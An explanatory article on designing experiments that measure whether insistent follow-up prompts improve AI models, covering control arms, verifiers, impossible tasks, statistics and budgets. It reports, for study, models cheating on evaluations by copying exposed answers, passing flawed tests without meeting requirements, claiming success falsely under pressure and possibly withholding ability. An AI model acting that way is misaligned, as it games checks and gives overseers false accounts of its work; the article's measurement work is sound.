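According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, while 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. All three rows use the same weights, tasks and runs.

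None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. If the model copied an answer, the run does not show whether it could have worked the answer out. Counting the run as a failure may therefore understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of its rivals.

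METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If so, the same pressure could appear to help or to harm, depending on how cheating is scored. For example, a message might make a model cheat on ten tasks it would otherwise have failed and on five it would otherwise have solved honestly. The message would add ten successes if cheating counts as success, but remove five if it counts as failure. Readers can't tell what a reported elicitation gap on tasks like these means without knowing which scoring rule was used.

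### What a verifier rules out

These failures do not discredit every gain from pushing a model. When a proof checker decides whether an attempt counts, agreeing with the user or confidently reporting success does not help. The extra proofs in *AutoformBench* and *OpenFrontiers* had to pass a check in Lean, so a more compliant tone cannot explain them. Pressure might still have increased the number of false claims in those experiments, but the checker would have easily rejected them. Agreement and invention could entirely explain reports without a verifier, such as a user's impression that a model improved after a scolding.

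The more attempts a model makes, the more likely a weak verifier is to accept a wrong solution. Suppose a task is impossible, but each attempt has a 2% chance of passing because of a flaw in the tests. After ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and after fifty it is about 64%. A model that learns from each rejection could get a false pass in fewer attempts. A test suite that is good enough when a model stops early may therefore be too weak when a harness makes the same model keep trying.

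Software tests often have this weakness because they check what a program returns on chosen inputs, not how it gets there. The hidden tests in *Under Pressure* accepted programs that could not have obeyed the rules, and some of METR's tasks exposed the answers they were meant to conceal. A proof checker is much harder to cheat, but it verifies only the formal statement it is given. If someone mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, a persistent model may prove the mistranslated version, and the checker will accept the proof.

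## How to measure the gap

Sending a model back to work with "don't give up" changes three things at once: the model uses more tokens, continues in a session that contains its earlier attempt, and receives an insistent message. *AutoformBench* and *OpenFrontiers* measured only the combined effect of these changes. Anyone with a model and a set of checkable tasks can separate the effects by running the same tasks under four conditions, called arms, and adding one change at a time.

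### Four arms

| Arm | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The model gets an ordinary prompt, and the run ends when it stops | Nothing |
| Fresh attempts | The model gets the same prompt in new sessions until it has spent as many tokens as the pressure arm used on that task | Computation |
| Neutral continuation | Whenever the model stops, the harness replies "continue" in the same session | Its earlier work |
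| Continuation with pressure | Whenever the model stops, the harness replies with an insistent message in the same session | Insistence |

The default prompt should be one that a competent user would write, because a careless one inflates every later gain.

Both continuation arms should start from the same point. The tester runs the default arm once on each task, saves the session when the model stops, and makes two copies of it. One copy receives "continue" and the other receives the insistent message, so a lucky first attempt helps both equally. The default run also counts as the first of the fresh attempts. Each copy gets the same number of messages, say five, and the same token limit.

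A verifier checks every submission, and a task counts as solved if any submission passes. This rule overstates how well the model would do for users without a verifier, who have to settle on one answer. For them, the tester should score the last answer in a continued session and the most common answer among the fresh attempts. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) suggests that the way an answer is chosen matters, since small models did worse when they picked the best of several sampled answers themselves than when the most common answer was used.

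### Splitting the gap

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester gives a model 100 tasks in each arm.

| Arm | Solved | Extra solves | Source of the extra solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 20 | | |
| Fresh attempts | 31 | 11 | Computation |
| Neutral continuation | 36 | 5 | Continuing in the same session |
| Continuation with pressure | 37 | 1 | Insistence |

A tester who ran only the default and pressure arms would see solves rise from 20 to 37 and might attribute all 17 extra solves to the insistent message. Running all four arms shows that 11 of the 17 come from computation, 5 from continuing and 1 from pressure, so typing "continue" would have produced 16 of them.

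Continuing a session keeps useful files and partial results, but it can also hurt performance because the model may repeat its old mistakes, as it often did in Gu and colleagues' experiments on short tasks. If neutral continuation had solved only 28 tasks, it would have solved three fewer than starting afresh.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. This design measures what insistence adds when the model is already being told to continue. An insistent sentence in the opening prompt might add more, because it could prevent the early stops that "continue" makes up for here. A tester interested in opening prompts, like the one OpenAI wrote for the cycle double cover conjecture, should add an arm with the sentence in the opening prompt and compare it with fresh default attempts that use the same number of tokens. A cue that the task is feasible also needs its own arm, because it gives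 the model information about the task.

### Keeping the token counts equal

Insistence may make a model work longer. If the pressure arm in the example used twice as many tokens as neutral continuation, the extra computation alone could explain the one additional task it solved. The tester should record how many tokens the model had spent when it solved each task, and plot the number of tasks solved against tokens for each arm. If the curves for the two continuation arms coincide but the pressure curve extends to more tokens, insistence only made the model work longer. If the pressure curve is higher at the same number of tokens, insistence made the work more productive.

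*Sample More, Reflect Less* also compares methods at equal compute. It measures how much compute each method used, then reads off a curve how well repeated sampling does with the same amount. The whole curve comes from one pool of sampled answers, which kept the compute needed for the comparison manageable. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, two well-known methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work did worse than repeated sampling with equal compute.

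In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), four models that repaired their own programs used 11% to 54% fewer tokens than models that made five fresh attempts, with broadly similar success rates. But only the models doing repairs received error messages, and the two conditions also differed in temperature, a setting for how randomly a model picks each token. The comparison can help someone choose between those two procedures, but it does not show how much continuing from an earlier attempt contributed by itself. In the four-arm design, every arm needs the same temperature and the same access to tests.

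Testers also have to decide which tokens to count. A model in a long session processes its history again at each step, so counting only the tokens it generates understates the compute needed to continue the session.

### Pushing on right answers too

A tester who can see the verifier's verdict may be tempted to push only when an answer is wrong. The push would then signal to the model that its answer was wrong, and the results would not show whether pushing also makes the model change right answers to wrong ones.

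*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example of such damage. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, a model solved 95.1% at the first attempt. When the researchers had it review every answer, it fixed 4 programs and broke 51, and the score fell to 66.5%. If they had asked it to review only the failures, they would have recorded the 4 repairs and none of the damage, for a score of about 97.6%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reviewing every answer fixed 5 and broke 1.

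The harness should send its follow-up messages whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The tester can then report how many tasks the model solved at any point and how many final answers were right. The difference is the number of tasks on which the model found the right answer and then abandoned it.

### Impossible tasks

A verifier keeps false claims of success out of the score, but the tester should still count them. To do so, the tester includes some impossible tasks, such as proving a false statement or writing a program that meets contradictory requirements. These tasks should look like the others, and the harness should push the model just as often on them. The false positive rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the model claims success.

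Suppose the invented experiment also included 50 impossible tasks, and the model claimed success on 4 of them after neutral messages and on 14 after insistent ones. The pressure would have led to one more solved task but ten more false claims. Even a model that made no false claims on 50 tasks could have an underlying false-claim rate of up to about 6%.

Open problems are a poor substitute for tasks built to be impossible, because a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Yao and colleagues included ten open problems in their test. In three runs, all with continuation and live web access, both proof checkers accepted a submission for one of them. The researchers review any such result before claiming a discovery, because an error in the formal statement is more likely than new mathematics. They report that no agent solved an open problem that lacked a published solution.

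### Several wordings

Testing one insistent message cannot show how insistence affects a model in general. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the wording of a false correction greatly changed how often small models accepted it. Several people should each write a few insistent messages and a few neutral ones before seeing any results, and the test harness should assign the messages at random. The tester should then report the average effect and how much it varies between wordings.

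The neutral arm also needs varied wording, since "continue" might work unusually well or badly. No message is perfectly neutral, because any request to go on suggests that the work is unfinished. But the neutral and pushing messages can at least be similar in length, and neither should mention the remaining budget or the state of the submission unless both do.

### Chance winners

With several wordings to choose from, testers will be tempted to report the best one. Suppose that nine prompts are equally good, and that a model answers 198 questions once with each. Its true accuracy is 50% with every prompt, and its errors are independent. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance deviation, is

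√(0.5 × 0.5 / 198) ≈ 3.6 percentage points.

The highest of nine such scores averages about 1.5 standard errors above their common mean. So the top-scoring prompt is expected to score about 5 points above the mean, even though it is no better than the others.

In their Wharton test of threats and rewards on GPQA Diamond, Meincke and colleagues also used nine prompts and 198 questions. But they asked each question 25 times per prompt, which under the same assumptions reduces the expected advantage of the best prompt to about 1 point.

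Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias comes from choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in an experiment where small Qwen models rewrote prompts and the best-scoring rewrite was selected. The researchers then scored the rewrites on separate questions, and the winner kept about as much of its advantage as they had predicted from sampling noise.

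The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends a three-way split, with 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls failing to separate tuning data from final data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

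Those proportions suit a long search for the best prompt, and the network calls them a rule of thumb. With only 100 tasks, they would leave 20 to 30 for the final comparison, enough to detect only a very large effect. A tester who compares a handful of messages written in advance needs little tuning and should keep most of the tasks for the final comparison.

### Forty prompts and a new set of problems

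*Less Is More* (Cázares, 2026) describes what happened when Cázares tried his carefully tuned prompts on new data. He had spent five weeks testing more than 40 prompts for a competition in which a model must decide whether one algebraic law implies another. For example, x ∗ y = y ∗ x does not imply (x ∗ y) ∗ z = x ∗ (y ∗ z). His prompts gave the model rules and counterexamples rather than pressure, but a tester choosing between insistent messages faces the same risk when moving to new data.

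One prompt for judging whether implications are true scored 78.3% on a set of 69 problems but only 60.0% on 50 problems from a second set. A model that always answered "false" would have scored 65% on the first set. The prompt included a rule that treated a certain pattern as a sign of "false". On the second set, where half of the implications were true, the rule wrongly rejected about half of the true ones.

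Cázares's best prompt scored 79.25% on 400 problems in his own tests, compared with 59.75% without it. In the competition's official evaluation it scored 55.5%, just below the 56.3% for a run without any such prompt. Cázares reports a shortfall of 4.3 points, but that figure matches the difference from the baseline in his own tests, not the official one. A simpler prompt's score fell less, from 71.8% in his tests to 65.3% in the official evaluation.

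Luck is unlikely to explain all of the original 19.5-point gain. If Cázares had tested 40 equally good prompts on 400 problems each, he could have expected the best to beat the average by only about 5 points. He blames a difference between the two samples of problems, but the official evaluation also used a different provider and allowed longer answers. Its sample size is unclear, because he gives it as 20 problems, and 55.5% is not a possible score on 20 problems answered once each.

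Setting aside a random part of the original 400 problems would have protected him from being misled by luck, but probably not from this failure, because those problems would have shared the same source and settings. Other entrants had similar trouble. One prompt scored 99.0% on one official set and 56.3% on another. A tester should also try a prompt on tasks from an independent source before recommending it for general use.

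### An exact test for paired results

When two arms use the same tasks, the tester can compare them task by task. Only a task that exactly one arm solves is evidence of which arm is better. If the arms are equally good, each such task is as likely to be solved by one arm as by the other.

In Yao and colleagues' closed-book test, GPT-6.1-sol solved 2 of 40 problems by default and 7 with continuation. If the seven include the original two, five problems changed, all in favour of continuation. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be 1/32. The usual test also counts an equally lopsided result in the other direction, which doubles the chance to 1/16, a p-value of about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If continuation gained six problems and lost one, p would be about 0.13, and if it gained seven and lost both of the original two, about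 0.18.

GPT-6.1-sol also had the largest closed-book gain of the seven agents, so choosing it for the test risks overstating the effect (the winner's curse). A simple correction for choosing among seven agents would raise the p-value from 0.06 to about 0.4. The live-web result for Claude Sonnet 5.5 is much stronger. The agent went from 6 solutions to 24, and p would be about 0.001 even if the two sets of solutions had no problem in common.

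Even a small p-value would not show that insistence helped, because GPT-6.1-sol also worked longer and the harness kept resuming the session until a submission passed a preliminary check. The model's median working time rose from 3.1 minutes to 180, enough for about 58 default attempts of median length. An arm with fresh attempts would show how much of the gain came from the extra computation.

### How many tasks and how many runs

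In the invented example, the model solved one more task under pressure than with neutral continuation. Suppose it solved five tasks only under pressure and four only with neutral continuation. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of pressure would run from about −5 to +7 percentage points. If the true effect were one point and outcomes differed between the two conditions on the same share of tasks, the tester would need about 7,000 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the true effect were five points and outcomes differed on 15% of tasks, the tester would need fewer than 500 for the same chance.

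One run per task can also mislead, because a model may solve a hard problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems and reports repeated attempts by GPT-6 Astra. The model solved two problems on every attempt, another on 2 of 4 attempts, and two more on 1 of 3 attempts each. If each arm had only one run at those last three problems, chance could easily make one arm look better than another.

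A model's score varies between identical runs even at a temperature of zero, the setting for minimum randomness. Cázares ran one prompt twice on the same 69 problems at that setting, and the model scored 73.9% and then 79.7%. A tester can measure this noise by running the default arm twice. A gain smaller than the typical difference between identical runs deserves little attention.

Running each of 40 tasks five times gives a better estimate for those 40 tasks, but it does not provide 200 independent tasks. The tester should average the runs for each task first, then compare the averages across tasks.

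### AISI's protocol and the case for curves

AISI published its structured protocol for elicitation experiments, a checklist, in July 2025. Researchers who follow it must establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test data from leaking into the development of the method, and report negative as well as positive results. Other items concern craft, such as fixing egregious failures, making sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that might help. AISI treats its advice on the more intuitive parts as norms that will change.

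The protocol is designed to find a model's best performance, so a researcher who has tried every prompting technique will have a better estimate of the elicited score but may not know which technique raised it. The researcher can then use the four-arm design to test the chosen message on tasks that were not used to select it.

The comparison is fair only if the tester treats all the arms alike. METR advises evaluators to tune their methods on a development set and then leave "real" failures uncorrected at test time, though they may fix spurious ones such as bugs. A tester who fixes a bug in one arm must make the same fix in the others. The International Network describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their aims and methods before collecting data. For a test of insistence, they should specify in advance that the main result is the difference between the two continuation arms,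 so that they cannot later promote whichever comparison turned out well.

AISI also recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget rather than a single score, since performance may still be rising when the budget runs out. The budget can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in cyber ability is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computation still lets a model solve harder tasks.

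Testers should plot success against budget for each arm, because the elicitation gap may be wide at one budget and absent at another. For example, a model that stops after a minute may gain a lot from its first "continue" and nothing from its tenth. Testers also need enough runs to trust the shape of the curves. AISI warns that its cyber samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget, but too small to estimate the success rates precisely.

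Epoch AI reports the results of different budgets separately. In its benchmark run, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each of the 68 Erdős problems, with a limit of $300 per problem, and solved two. Further attempts with larger budgets and varied agent setups brought the total to five. Reaching those five cost over $220,000 in all, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so none could have been completed within the benchmark's limit. Epoch AI keeps 2 of 68 as the official score and publishes the costs of the others, so readers can see how much more was spent to solve five.

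A one-sentence result can include most of these conditions. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It limits the claim to its own test setup, 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those it used. An equivalent statement for the invented experiment would include the model, harness, token limit, all four scores out of 100, and the number of false claims on the impossible tasks.

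### What a null result can rule out

If pressure does no better than neutral continuation, the confidence interval for the difference between them shows how large an effect the experiment can exclude. An interval from −5 to +7 points makes a 15-point benefit very unlikely for that model on similar tasks, with the same messages and budget, but a 3-point benefit or loss remains possible.

The choice of tasks can also produce a null result. If the model solves nearly every task by default, pressure can barely improve its score, and if the tasks are far beyond the model, no message will help. The most informative tasks are those the model solves on some attempts but not others. Even with these, gains on some tasks may cancel losses on others, which only repeated runs can reveal.

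Pushing a model can help even when a test finds no effect from insistence. In the invented example, a user who kept pushing would nearly double the number of solved tasks, although the insistent wording contributed almost nothing. It would make sense to send the model back to work, or start it again, without worrying about what to say.

A result in which all four arms score about the same is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also be withholding what it can do, the budget may be too small, or the harness may be faulty. As *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out, a pass rate alone does not show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

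Transcripts can narrow the possibilities by showing whether the messages reached the model, whether it used its tools afterwards and where each attempt failed. When a run stalls, as most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's did in *OpenFrontiers*, the transcript shows that the messages did not get the model working again, but it does not show what the model would have achieved if it had resumed.
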